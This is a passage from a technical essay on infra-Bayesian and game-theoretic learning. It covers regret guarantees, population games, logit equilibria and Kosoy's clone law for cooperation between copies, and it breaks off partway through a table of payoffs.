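Σ μ(q) min [E_p u(a, y) + R(p‖q)/λ]

where the sum runs over the models q, and the minimum is over all distributions p of the outcome y. E_p u(a, y) is the expected payoff under p, and R(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the model. As in infra-Bayesianism, one can imagine an adversary who picks the distribution. But Murphy chooses freely within the limits of a hypothesis, whereas this adversary can go beyond any model at a price that rises with the distance. The number λ measures the learner's concern that its models are wrong, and a higher λ makes distance cheaper.

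For example, suppose a gamble pays 3 or 0 with equal probability under the learner's only model. When λ is close to zero, the gamble is worth about 1.5, as it is for an ordinary Bayesian, but when λ = 1 it is worth only 0.64. The learner prefers a guaranteed payoff of 1 to the gamble when λ exceeds about 0.48.

The concern λ grows when the models explain past observations badly and shrinks when they explain them well. The learner's long-run behavior depends on how severely it judges its models. A lenient learner attributes too much of the misfit to chance, and its actions converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A demanding learner treats early failures as seriously as persistent ones, and if its models are wrong, it ends up planning for the worst case. An intermediate learner judges the fit as a statistician would. Lanzani proves that only this standard both secures the minmax payoff when all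 the models are wrong and leads to no regret when one of them is right. However, the actions of a learner who uses it may never converge. In one of Lanzani's applications, a central bank follows a cautious policy, whose effects its models explain well. Its concern falls, so it tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the effects of that policy badly, so the bank returns to the cautious one.

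Doubt of this kind would not help the player who mistakes tit-for-tat for a coin. That player's models fit perfectly, so its doubt would fade. If the doubt did grow, it would only strengthen the case for defection, which guarantees a payoff of at least 1. To cooperate, the player needs a reason to expect a good payoff from cooperation.

### A false model or a weaker true claim

An infra-Bayesian can have such a reason without a full model of the opponent. For example, it can use the earlier hypothesis that the opponent answers cooperation with cooperation and may otherwise do anything. With γ = 0.99, this hypothesis guarantees the player 1.98 against tit-for-tat, whereas the misspecified Bayesian gets 1.02. Yet in the resting state of constant defection, the Bayesian's model predicts every move correctly, while the infra-Bayesian hypothesis makes no prediction after a defection. The Kullback–Leibler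 divergence is low for models that accurately forecast the results of the player's current behavior, but such forecasts can be useless for deciding whether to change that behavior.

The two learners also differ in whether an observation can prove them wrong. No observation can refute the belief that the opponent tosses a coin of unknown bias, because every finite sequence of moves has positive probability under that belief. A single defection by the opponent after the player cooperated refutes the infra-Bayesian hypothesis. Against an opponent who always defects, a player who cooperates from the start learns in the second round that the hypothesis is false, having lost 2 in total compared with constant defection.

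The worst-case players of Battigalli and colleagues are closer to infra-Bayesians, but they consider every possibility that their data do not rule out. If such a player has always defected against an opponent who defects, its data do not rule out that the opponent will never cooperate, so it keeps defecting. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include an assumption about an action that the player has not tried, which gives the player a reason to try it.

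This advantage depends on having a useful hypothesis that is true. An infra-Bayesian who assumes only that the opponent may do anything will defect forever, like the misspecified Bayesian. A Bayesian could also handle tit-for-tat by adding models in which the opponent reacts to the player's last move. An infra-Bayesian with the useful hypothesis needs to assume less, because that hypothesis doesn't specify how the opponent responds to defection. A Bayesian with a false model of those responses may still learn to cooperate, but the convergence theorems guarantee only that if its play settles, that play will be optimal under its best-fitting model.

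## What an infra-Bayesian learner is guaranteed against any opponent

The hypothesis "my opponent may do anything" is true of every opponent, so a player who holds it doesn't need the grain of truth assumption that theorems about Bayesian players depend on. The value of this hypothesis is the player's maximin payoff. A patient learner with low infra-Bayesian regret on this hypothesis therefore earns at least about its maximin payoff in the long run, whether it faces a fixed strategy, another learner or an enemy who has read its source code. Any other true hypothesis can raise this guarantee but cannot lower it.

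### Securing the maximin payoff

A player who knows the payoffs can work out a maximin strategy and use it from the start, and one who doesn't can still learn to do as well. Suppose the first player in matching pennies can show heads, show tails or toss a fair coin, but doesn't know the payoffs of these options. It uses the option with the highest average payoff so far and tries the others at ever longer intervals.

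An opponent might let this player win with heads for 100 rounds and then beat heads every time. Over the next 100 rounds, the average for heads falls from 1 to 1/2. The coin's average stays close to 1/2 whatever the opponent does, so heads is now no better than the coin, and the player gives it up. The player never keeps using an option for long when its average is well below 1/2, so the player's overall average cannot end up well below 1/2 either.

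*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies this kind of problem in general. Each option has a fixed credal set of outcomes that the learner doesn't know, and an adversary picks from that set in every round. The paper's algorithm builds on a classic method that always takes the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Either the estimate is right and the learner does well, or the learner finds out that it is wrong, which can't happen too often.

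Appel and Kosoy prove regret bounds for much broader classes of hypotheses, against opponents who change over time and react to the learner's past moves. Their learner measures how far its best estimate of the opponent's behavior is from the behaviors a hypothesis allows, and doesn't penalize the hypothesis for allowing others. If it estimates that the opponent cooperates with probability 0.5, the hypothesis "between 0.3 and 1" fits perfectly, but "between 0.6 and 1" does not fit.

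### Zero-sum games

When the players' interests are directly opposed, these one-sided guarantees determine the outcome. Suppose the payoffs in each round add up to a constant c, and let v be the value of the game, which is the first player's maximin payoff. The second player's maximin payoff is then c − v. If the players' average payoffs u₁ and u₂ fall short of their maximin payoffs by at most ε₁ and ε₂, then, because u₁ + u₂ = c,

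v − ε₁ ≤ u₁ ≤ v + ε₂

In matching pennies, c is 1 and v is 1/2. If each player comes within 0.01 of its guarantee, both average payoffs lie between 0.49 and 0.51. As the players become more patient and their regret goes to zero, their payoffs converge to the value of the game. Foster and Young showed that some player's forecasts may stay bad forever, but this does no harm here because neither player has to forecast the other's moves.

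Both players need private randomness for this. An opponent who knows a player's deterministic policy can compute each move and win every round, so the policy guarantees only 0. If both learners are deterministic, their guarantees add up to 0 and don't determine how they divide the payoff of 1 per round. Tossing a coin doesn't help if the opponent sees the result before moving.

Players whose payoffs converge also don't necessarily end up tossing coins. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, the second repeats heads, tails, tails, heads, and each switches permanently to coin tossing if the other leaves the pattern. They match in every other round, so both average 1/2. Each loses at most one round to a deviation, so each policy secures almost 1/2 against any opponent. The two policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game with a small ε, because neither player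 can get more than the value plus the amount by which the other's guarantee falls short of it. While both follow the pattern, neither randomizes, and their moves never settle at the equilibrium of the stage game.

### Games with something to gain from cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can meet the same guarantee by defecting forever and getting 1 each. They also meet it if both cooperate in half of the rounds and only the second player defects in the other half, which gives the first player 1 on average and the second 2.5. In the Stag Hunt, both players can meet it by always hunting hare.

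Maximin and minimax payoffs coincide in two-player games, so by the folk theorem, any achievable pair of payoffs above both players' guarantees arises in some Nash equilibrium between patient players. In this sense, the payoffs of two infra-Bayesian learners always approach equilibrium payoffs. This conclusion is weak because almost any payoffs the players might reasonably end up with are equilibrium payoffs. To reach such payoffs, the players need to learn only the rules of the game, not how the other player thinks.

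The policies themselves need not be in equilibrium. For example, a player secures 1 in the long run by cooperating as long as its average payoff so far is at least 1 and defecting otherwise. Two such players cooperate forever and get 2 each, but either could get 2.5 by defecting in every second round, and the other would keep cooperating.

With three players, even the payoffs may lie outside the equilibrium range. Suppose the first player goes left or right while the two others each show heads or tails. The first player gets 0 if it goes left and both others show heads, or if it goes right and both show tails. Otherwise it gets 1. Choosing a direction at random guarantees it 1/2, and no strategy guarantees more.

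The other two players can hold the first player to 1/2 only if they coordinate their choices in a way it can't foresee. If they choose independently, they hurt it most by each tossing a fair coin. Both then show heads with probability 1/4, so going left earns 3/4, and so does going right. The first player's minimax payoff is therefore 3/4, and no Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives it less. But if the others alternate between both showing heads and both showing tails, and the first player keeps choosing its direction at random, it gets 1/2 on average. This satisfies the maximin guarantee, although the first player could get 1 by noticing the pattern.

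### No-regret learning

Mainstream learning theory has a different guarantee against arbitrary opponents. External regret compares a player's total payoff with what the best single action would have earned against the moves the opponent actually made:

max Σ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the two players' moves in round t, and the maximum is over all fixed actions a. A no-regret algorithm makes this sum grow more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. It also secures the maximin payoff, because for any record of the opponent's moves, at least one fixed action would have earned that much. It does better against weak opponents. For example, if the opponent in matching pennies shows heads in 70% of rounds, a no-regret player who wants to match gets about 0.7 per round.

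Tit-for-tat exposes the flaw in this standard. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whichever move the opponent makes, so external regret equals the number of rounds in which the player cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, always cooperating therefore has a regret of 1 per round and always defecting has none, even though always cooperating earns about twice as much. Every no-regret algorithm must cooperate in a fraction of rounds that shrinks to zero, whoever its opponent is.

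The calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, although tit-for-tat would have responded differently if the player had acted differently. Kosoy's thesis describes the benchmark as a "modest" goal that concerns only short-term counterfactuals. Infra-Bayesian regret compares whole policies, so it can account for the opponent's reactions, but only if the player has a hypothesis about them, such as the earlier hypothesis that the opponent answers cooperation with cooperation.

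*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) examines whether players benefit from low regret when their opponents are also learners. It also considers swap regret, a stricter measure of how much better a player would have done by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used it. If both players have vanishing swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over pairs of moves from which a mediator could draw recommendations that neither player would want to disobey.

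For example, suppose an inspector gets 2 if a worker works unchecked, 0 if the worker shirks unchecked, and 1 for checking in either case. The worker gets 0 for working, 1 for shirking unchecked and −1 for getting caught. If both have vanishing swap regret, they end up checking and working half the time, and the inspector averages 1. But if the inspector commits to checking at random in 51% of rounds, the worker learns always to work, and the inspector averages 1.49. Brown and colleagues show that in almost any game without an equilibrium in deterministic actions, at least one player can gain substantially by making such a commitment instead of minimizing swap regret. (Exact matching pennies is an exception, since commitment gains nothing in a zero-sum game.)

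They also prove an analogue of the folk theorem. For any correlated equilibrium, some pair of algorithms converges to it and still has low swap regret against every other opponent. The algorithms follow an agreed schedule and fall back on ordinary no-regret learning if the other player violates it too often. So even a strong guarantee against arbitrary opponents doesn't determine which equilibrium two learners reach.

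### Games with changing states

A learner can no longer be guaranteed to match the best strategy in hindsight when moves change the situation the players face next. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner who plays K episodes of H steps each. The players' moves determine the payoffs and the next state. The learner observes both, but not the opponent's moves.

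The hard case resembles a combination lock. The learner makes H binary choices and gets a reward only if all of them are right. The correct combination stays the same, but the opponent scrambles the intermediate states at random, so the learner gets no useful feedback before the end. With H = 20, there are about a million combinations. In hindsight, one policy would have opened the lock in every episode, and no learner can compete with that policy until it has played on the order of 2^H episodes.

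Tian and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the minimax value of the game, which is also the benchmark for infra-Bayesian regret if the opponent may do anything. Their algorithm is computationally efficient, and its regret over K episodes grows like K^(2/3) against any opponent. Appel and Kosoy treat the problem as a special case of their own, with Murphy in the opponent's role, and improve the rate to √K, but their algorithm is not efficient. Over a million episodes, and ignoring constants, the better rate reduces the average regret per episode from 0.01 to 0.001.

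*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduces a higher benchmark, the empirical Nash value. It is defined against the worst of the policies the opponent actually used, chosen separately in each state, rather than against the worst conceivable opponent. If the opponent never changes its policy, this value is what a best response would earn. In *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) achieve regret of order √K by this measure against any opponent, though again without an efficient algorithm. Appel and Kosoy had already reached this order for the minimax value in 2025, although Liu, Luo and colleagues call theirs the first such worst-case bound for either benchmark.

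Whether the higher benchmark rewards cooperation depends on what counts as an episode. Suppose each episode is one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the opponent plays tit-for-tat from one episode to the next. Against a learner that always defects, the opponent uses both cooperation and defection, so the benchmark is 1 and the learner has no regret. Suppose instead that each episode is a match of 20 rounds, after which the opponent starts afresh. Tit-for-tat is then an unchanging policy, and the benchmark is the 41 points that a player gets by cooperating for 19 rounds and defecting in the last, compared with 22 for constant defection. A learner with low regret must therefore learn to cooperate within each match, but it can do so only because the opponent carries no memory from one match to the next.

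### Ambiguity that shrinks with experience

The hypothesis "my opponent may do anything" remains as vague after a thousand rounds as it was at the start. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman (2009), in *Learning in games using the imprecise Dirichlet model*, consider players whose ambiguity declines. They modify fictitious play, an old learning rule in which each player treats the opponent as a coin with a fixed, unknown bias and responds to the observed frequencies. Their players start with a set of priors instead of one. If the opponent has chosen an action n times in t rounds, the player's probability for that action ranges from

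n/(t + r) to (n + r)/(t + r)

where r is the weight of its initial ignorance. With r = 2, this interval is 0 to 1 at the start and 0.5 to 0.7 after five occurrences in eight rounds.

This is the contaminated belief from the stag hunt with some doubt, where a share ε of the belief can be anything, and here ε = r/(t + r). This formula gives the missing rule for how experience reduces ε. In that game, where two stag hunters get 4 each and hare pays 3, joint stag hunting requires ε to be at most 1/4. With r = 2, seven rounds of joint stag hunting reduce ε to 2/9. From then on, stag is the only best response to anything in either hunter's belief set, so the hunters never switch to hare. They settle on hare much faster, after a single round in which both hunt it.

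Quaeghebeur and de Cooman prove that such absorption occurs in general once the players' belief sets support only one combination of moves and that combination is a strict equilibrium, meaning that each player has a unique best response. They also prove that if play settles on one pair of actions, or if the action frequencies converge, the limit is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that play converges.

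Players can do badly even when the frequencies of their moves converge to an equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Quaeghebeur and de Cooman give an example in which players with precise priors miss each other every evening, although their frequencies converge to an equilibrium in which they would sometimes meet. Players with sets of priors often have several acceptable moves, so they are likely to break this pattern.

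For zero-sum games, Quaeghebeur and de Cooman suggest the maximin rule, but applying it to a shrinking set no longer secures the maximin payoff. With r = 2, the first player in matching pennies tosses a coin as long as the numbers of heads and tails it has seen differ by at most 2. Once they differ by 3, it shows the more frequent side for certain. An opponent who knows this can show heads until heads lead by 3, then alternate tails and heads. The player then alternates between certain defeat and tossing a coin, and averages 1/4, because its beliefs have become precise about a fixed bias that the opponent doesn't have.

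### A working infra-Bayesian learner

Aryal and colleagues had to find a finite way to store and update an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs. Their agent represents each possibility by a probability distribution with a scale factor and an added constant, called the offset. When an observation rules out some branches of the future, the agent adds to the offset the payoff it would have received in those branches. It stores only the corner points of each set of possibilities, because the worst case always occurs at one of them.

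The offset prevents the change of plan in the earlier three-road example. Let β be the unknown probability of road B. After learning that the opponent did not take C, the agent keeps as its offset the 2/3 − β that it would have won there. Guessing B is still worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 whatever β is, so the agent sticks to its plan.

In one experiment, each of two options gives a reward of 1 with a probability that may change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first option and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chooses the second, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4, even if the first has given more reward so far. A Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, although a uniform prior would lead to the same choice.

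Aryal and colleagues also test Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly switches to taking only the closed box when α exceeds 0.55. It knows α and the payoffs from the start, so it has nothing to learn.

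The infra-Bayesian agent does learn in an experiment with two options that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better option also occasionally costs 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the option with the higher expected payoff.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
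|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution protects the agent from a badly wrong prior. It sacrifices little reward when most worlds are risky, but a lot when most are safe. A regret of 39.6 amounts to choosing the worse option 99 times and losing 0.4 each time.

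The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state does not change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. It cannot represent the hypothesis that an opponent answers cooperation with cooperation, because that requires remembering the previous round. All the experiments involve a single learner, so they provide no evidence about what happens when two such agents play each other.

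### Five possible worlds

Kosoy has proposed a list of five ways the theory of many agents could turn out, modeled on Russell Impagliazzo's five possible worlds for computational complexity:

- In Nihiland, there is no coherent theory even of a single rational agent. Kosoy considers this unlikely.
- In Discordia, there is a theory of single agents but none of several together. Conflict and failures of coordination may then persist however sophisticated the agents are.
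- In Linguistica, agents fall into types, and only agents of the same type have strong guarantees with each other. Reflective oracles are an example, with one type for each oracle.
- In Economica, one theory covers all agents, but it includes requirements that make sense only for agents who deal with others.
- In Harmonia, strong guarantees between agents follow from requirements that a solitary agent would already have reason to meet.

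We can't tell from the maximin guarantee which of these is right, because it holds against opponents of every type and is too weak to count as a strong guarantee. Kosoy also allows for worlds on the border between Linguistica and Economica, where agents of different types can expect more than their maximin payoffs from each other, but less than agents of the same type can expect. How we classify such a world would depend on whether the guarantees weaken gradually as agents become less alike or collapse at the first small difference.

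## Populations of learners and players with limited memory

Repeated games have so many equilibria that learners reaching one means little. Kosoy therefore proposes studying learners in population games, where far fewer outcomes are stable. Each role in the stage game has its own population. In every round, players are randomly sorted into groups with one member from each population, and each group plays the stage game once. The populations are so large that two players almost never meet twice.

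Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the threat of punishment. When players meet a new opponent each round who knows nothing about their past defections, tit-for-tat players cannot punish a defector, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium, as in a single round.

In a mortal population game, each player also dies with probability 1 − γ after every round, and a newborn with an empty history takes its place. Players maximize their total payoff over their lives. Since a player survives n more rounds with probability γⁿ, this amounts to discounting by γ.

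### From one round to the next

Let μᵢ be the distribution of histories in population i. To find the distribution in the next round, draw one history from each population, let each player act as its policy prescribes, and append the outcome to the history of player i. Call the resulting distribution T̂ᵢ(μ). Death then replaces a share 1 − γ of the histories with the empty history ∅:

Tᵢ(μ) = γ T̂ᵢ(μ) + (1 − γ) δ_∅

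where δ_∅ is the distribution that puts all its weight on ∅. Together, the maps Tᵢ form a map T from the state of all populations to their state one round later. At a fixed point of T, individuals go on learning and dying, but the populations as a whole stay the same.

For example, suppose that every player in the stag hunt hunts stag in its first round, and afterwards does so whenever at least half of its past partners did, and let γ be 0.99. Everybody hunting stag is a fixed point, because nobody ever sees anything else. At another fixed point, about 1.03% of the players hunt stag. These are the newborns, who make up 1% of each population, and a few young players who happened to meet newborns.

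### Why a fixed point exists

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's overview of open problems, states that a fixed point exists whatever policies the players use. The proof relies on Schauder's theorem, which says that every continuous map from a compact convex set into itself has a fixed point. In a compact set, every sequence has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. But the set of all distributions over finite histories is not compact. For example, a sequence of populations in which everyone is one round old, then two, then three, and so on approaches a population of infinitely old players, whose histories are not finite.

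The age distribution solves this problem. In the long run, a share (1 − γ)γᵗ of the players is t rounds old, because each round shrinks any deviation from these shares by a factor of γ. The proof considers only populations that already have these shares. T preserves them, and so does mixing two populations, which makes the set convex. A limit of such populations has the same shares, and since these add up to 1, they leave no room for infinitely old players. (Technically, the proof pads each history with blanks to infinite length, because infinite sequences over a finite alphabet form a compact space.)

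To establish continuity, the proof treats two histories as close if they first differ in a late round. Two populations that are close in this sense can differ substantially only in the histories of old players. With γ = 0.99, only about 4 players in 100,000 are at least 1000 rounds old, so players that old have little effect on the next round.

### Why fixed points are close to Nash equilibria

At a fixed point, a player faces the same distribution of opponents in every round, so it observes independent draws from that distribution. Suppose its policy learns to respond well to such draws. As γ approaches 1, the share of young players who are still learning approaches zero in each population. Almost everybody then plays nearly a best response, and the average behavior of the populations is close to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In the second stag hunt example, the roughly 1% who hunt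 stag each lose about 1 in that round, so the average loss is about 0.01. With γ = 0.999, the average loss is about 0.001.

This requires very little of the learner. Even fictitious play is enough, and a Bayesian or infra-Bayesian learner needs only a prior that covers independent draws from any fixed distribution. The grain-of-truth problem disappears because the population's overall behavior is easy to describe, even if each member is as complex as the player.

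No player needs to randomize. In matching pennies, half the first players may show heads because their past opponents happened to show heads more often, while the other half show tails. A first player drawn at random from this population is as unpredictable as a coin toss, although each one follows a deterministic rule.

The argument also requires a learner to do well uniformly over all possible distributions, not just eventually against each one, because the fixed point changes with γ. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, make this point about several economic models in which patience affects what people are learning about. Players who count frequencies meet this condition in the games considered here, because the standard error of an observed frequency after t rounds is at most 1/(2√t) whatever the true probability, and a small error in the frequency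 can cause only a small loss.

### When players must experiment

Economists have studied similar populations since *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993), which considered Bayesian players who have finite lives and meet at random. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (2017) introduced random lifetimes into this line of work, with the same age shares as in a mortal population game. The stage game can have several steps, and players observe only what happens in their own matches, so they may have to experiment to learn how opponents would respond to a move they rarely make.

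Levine and Fudenberg show that steady states approach Nash equilibrium as players become patient and long-lived, provided that lifetimes grow faster than patience. This condition excludes Kosoy's players, who discount the future only because they may die. Fudenberg and He prove convergence for any relative rates of growth. Their proof compares an optimal player with one who tries every action many times and then keeps the one that did best. This comparison bounds the loss that the optimal player expects under its own beliefs. To turn this into a bound on its actual loss, they require the prior to stay within constant factors of a standard prior that treats the opponents' choices at different points in the game as independent.

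Some such condition is necessary. Fudenberg and He construct a three-player game in which the players' priors are continuous and rule nothing out, yet a non-Nash outcome persists however patient the players are and however long they live. The priors link an opponent's behavior at different points in the game so strongly that a player's observations at one point increasingly discourage it from experimenting elsewhere.

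Even when learning leads to a Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium may not be a good one. *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models* (Clark, Fudenberg and He, 2022) gives an example in which the first player can stay out, test or enter. The second player then goes left or right without knowing whether the first has tested or entered. Each cell lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

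| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Test | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Enter | 2, 1 | −5, −1 |

Testing always gives a first player a lower payoff than staying out, but it reveals how second players behave. It also has a higher expected payoff than entering if the first player thinks the probability of left is below 4/7. If young first players experiment by testing, second players mostly meet testers and learn to go right. First players would then lose 5 by entering, so experienced ones stay out. Clark and colleagues prove that, for suitable priors, this outcome can persist as players become patient and long-lived, although both players would be better off if the first entered and the second went left.

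### Whether play reaches a fixed point

None of these results shows that a population that starts away from a fixed point will approach one. If the opponents' behavior stayed constant, the population would converge, because after n rounds only a share γⁿ of its original members would still be alive, and the other members' histories would not depend on how the population started. But when several populations learn at once, each keeps changing what the others observe.

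*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open whether any fixed points must be attractors, which populations approach if they start close enough, and how close is enough. Kosoy also asks whether almost all starting points lead to some fixed point and whether every Nash equilibrium has a corresponding fixed point. In the stag hunt example, populations that start with only newborns hunt stag forever. If all the players start with memories of a hundred rounds of hare, the populations end up at the other fixed point.

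Kosoy argues that convergence is guaranteed in two-player zero-sum games because each player can learn to secure its maximin payoff. As in repeated games, this need not determine which moves the players make. Kosoy conjectures that the result extends to nearly zero-sum games.

### Selecting equilibria by noise

Population games may explain how learners arrive at the equilibria of classical game theory, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma the equilibrium is mutual defection. Another of Kosoy's proposals returns to the repeated game and is meant to eliminate its bad equilibria. In it, players choose with some noise from a limited set of simple strategies.

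In a logit equilibrium, a player uses each strategy s with probability

P(s) = exp(λU(s)) / Σ exp(λU(s′))

where U(s) is its expected utility against the other players' mixed strategies and the sum runs over all available strategies s′. At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as λ grows it comes closer to a best response. Better strategies are always more likely, but strategies that are almost equally good have almost equal probabilities.

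Suppose γ is 0.999, λ is 50, and the only strategies are tit-for-tat and always-defect. Against always-defect, tit-for-tat earns 0.999 and always-defect earns 1. The 0.001 difference comes entirely from the first round. It is so small that a player whose opponent is certain to play always-defect still uses tit-for-tat with probability 0.49, so mutual defection is not a logit equilibrium.

Against an even mix of the two strategies, tit-for-tat earns about 1.5 and always-defect about 1.0. With λ = 50, this gap makes tit-for-tat about e²⁵, or 70 billion, times as likely as always-defect. Since each player uses tit-for-tat with probability at least 0.49 whatever the other does, both must use it almost always. In the only logit equilibrium, the probability of always-defect is about 2 × 10⁻²².

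With less noise (λ = 50,000), the loss of 0.001 would reduce tit-for-tat's weight against a defector by a factor of e⁵⁰, and mutual defection would again be an equilibrium. With more noise (λ = 1), players would use tit-for-tat only about two thirds of the time.

### Adding unconditional cooperators

Kosoy's argument compares only tit-for-tat and always-defect, but the proposed set of strategies also includes always-cooperate.

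| | Against always-cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 2 | 0.999 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1.002 | 1 |

When defectors are almost extinct, always-cooperate does as well as tit-for-tat, so noise makes the two about equally common. But against an even mix of them, always-defect earns 2.001, slightly more than either. Defectors therefore return, and because they hurt always-cooperate more than tit-for-tat, they shift the balance back toward tit-for-tat. With the same γ and λ, the symmetric logit equilibrium has about 54.8% tit-for-tat, 44.8% always-cooperate and 0.4% always-defect, so players still mostly cooperate, but defection is far more common than before.

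The full set contains eight strategies, each specifying a first move and a reply to each possible last move of the opponent. Two of them do the opposite of the opponent's last move. They exploit unconditional cooperators and, unlike always-defect, still average 1.5 against tit-for-tat. A rough calculation gives an equilibrium with about 70% tit-for-tat, 27% players who cooperate unconditionally from the first or second round, and 2% who do the opposite of the opponent's last move. The share of this last group shrinks as λ grows, which fits Kosoy's claim that the probability of cooperating forever approaches 1.

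That claim concerns a limit in which λ goes to infinity while λ(1 − γ) goes to zero. Players then become nearly optimal overall, but the noise remains large enough to hide the loss from a single bad round. Kosoy conjectures that in this limit, every logit equilibrium of any repeated game is Pareto-efficient if the strategies are finite-state machines (programs with a fixed amount of memory) with enough states. Kosoy is unsure whether the number of states needs an upper bound, and has also considered excluding strategies such as grim trigger that change their behavior permanently. A bound could matter because the number of machines grows very fast with the number of states, and a huge number of poor strategies can together be likely even if each is very unlikely.

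*Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) proves a related result for games in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. Each player assigns a small probability to the other following some fixed strategy that remembers only a limited number of rounds. When the game repeats many times, an equilibrium without randomization exists, and all such equilibria give payoffs close to those of the best outcome. This covers the stag hunt but not the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player would rather exploit the other than cooperate.

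### Seeing or remembering only part of the past

Players in a population can also cooperate if they can see what their opponents did to others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player copies its current opponent's move from the previous round. A player who defects once gains 1, but then loses 2 when its next opponent defects in return. That opponent then has a defection on its record, so its next opponent defects against it, and this continues from player to player until one with a defection on its record dies.

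If players see each other's entire histories, the game resembles an ordinary repeated game, and the folk theorem again allows almost any outcome. Kosoy makes the same comparison for players who can read each other's source code, since a player's policy and history together determine its next move. Kosoy suggests that efficient outcomes might follow if players instead see only a fixed, finite part of an opponent's history, or only the output of a small finite-state machine run on the history or source code.

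Players might also see everything but have little memory. With a fixed amount of memory, regret usually cannot go to zero, because the player cannot store probabilities precisely enough. Kosoy thinks memory proportional to the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ) may be enough for learning. With γ = 0.999, for example, a player lives for about 1000 rounds and needs only about 10 bits to count how often something has happened in that time. Whether players with this memory limit would reach efficient outcomes is an open question.

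A model presented in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* suggests that limited records alone will not be enough for efficiency. In the model, players from large populations are matched at random, with limited records of past play. If a record can depend on both players' actions in a match, equilibria can support any action that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the stage game. Records of only a player's own actions support fewer, and they don't show whether a player defected to punish a defector or without provocation. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone ignoring the records and defecting is also an equilibrium, however much the records contain. Limited information could therefore lead to efficiency only if something else, such as noise or the way players learn, rules out this equilibrium.

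## Cooperation between copies and similar agents

Two copies of a program can cooperate without records, noise or threats of punishment, because neither can defect while the other cooperates. Suppose two deterministic copies play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They start with the same empty history, so they make the same first move. Each then sees that both players made that move, so their second moves also match, as do all later ones. However a copy experiments, it always gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Kosoy points out that even a simple learner will therefore settle on the best symmetric outcome. This also works if the copies randomize with a shared random number generator. If they randomize independently, their moves can differ, and a copy that defects sometimes gets 3.

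Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's name for cooperation that agents reach because they reason alike. But behaving identically can also hurt agents. Two identical drivers that reach a crossing at the same time will both go or both wait. They can do better if each sees which road it is on, because their shared program can then make the driver on the main road go and the other wait.

### The clone law

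Kosoy uses such roles to extend cooperation between copies to asymmetric games. Exact copies have the same utility function but may receive different payoffs. For example, each may want to maximize the number on its own screen, while the two screens show different numbers.

Each agent can treat its copies as it would treat the predictor in Newcomb's problem, because what a copy does in another role is exactly what the agent would have done there. Kosoy's clone law is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis that expresses this in three steps:

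1. Murphy predicts the agent's behavior in every role.
2. A random draw gives the agent one of the roles.
3. The agent plays that role, and the other players behave as Murphy predicted for theirs.

Murphy has to predict before the draw, and this order matters. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses about predictors usually give the agent an unlimited reward if it ever contradicts a prediction, so Murphy avoids errors that could be exposed. If the draw came first, an agent in the first role would never act in the second, and Murphy could safely predict terrible behavior there. With the prediction first, an error about any role has some chance of being exposed. The clone law is therefore not just a mixture of separate hypotheses for the separate roles.

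Since Murphy predicts correctly, a policy π in a game with two roles earns

w₁u₁(π) + w₂u₂(π)

where w₁ and w₂ are the probabilities of the roles and uᵢ(π) is the payoff in role i when π governs both players. The optimal policy maximizes this weighted sum. If both weights are positive, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, because any gain for one role without a loss to the other would increase the sum. Kosoy calls this line of research the infra-Bayesian veil of ignorance, after the thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their place in it.

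In the following game, each player can help or refuse. If the first player helps, that player loses 2 and the second gains 3. If the second player helps, that player loses 1 and the first gains 4. Each cell lists the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second helps | Second refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First helps | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| First refuses | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Refusing is better for each player whatever the other does, so in the only Nash equilibrium of a single round both refuse. Under the clone law, the four deterministic policies have these values:

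| | Weights 1/2 and 1/2 | Weights 2/3 and 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 4 | 4 |
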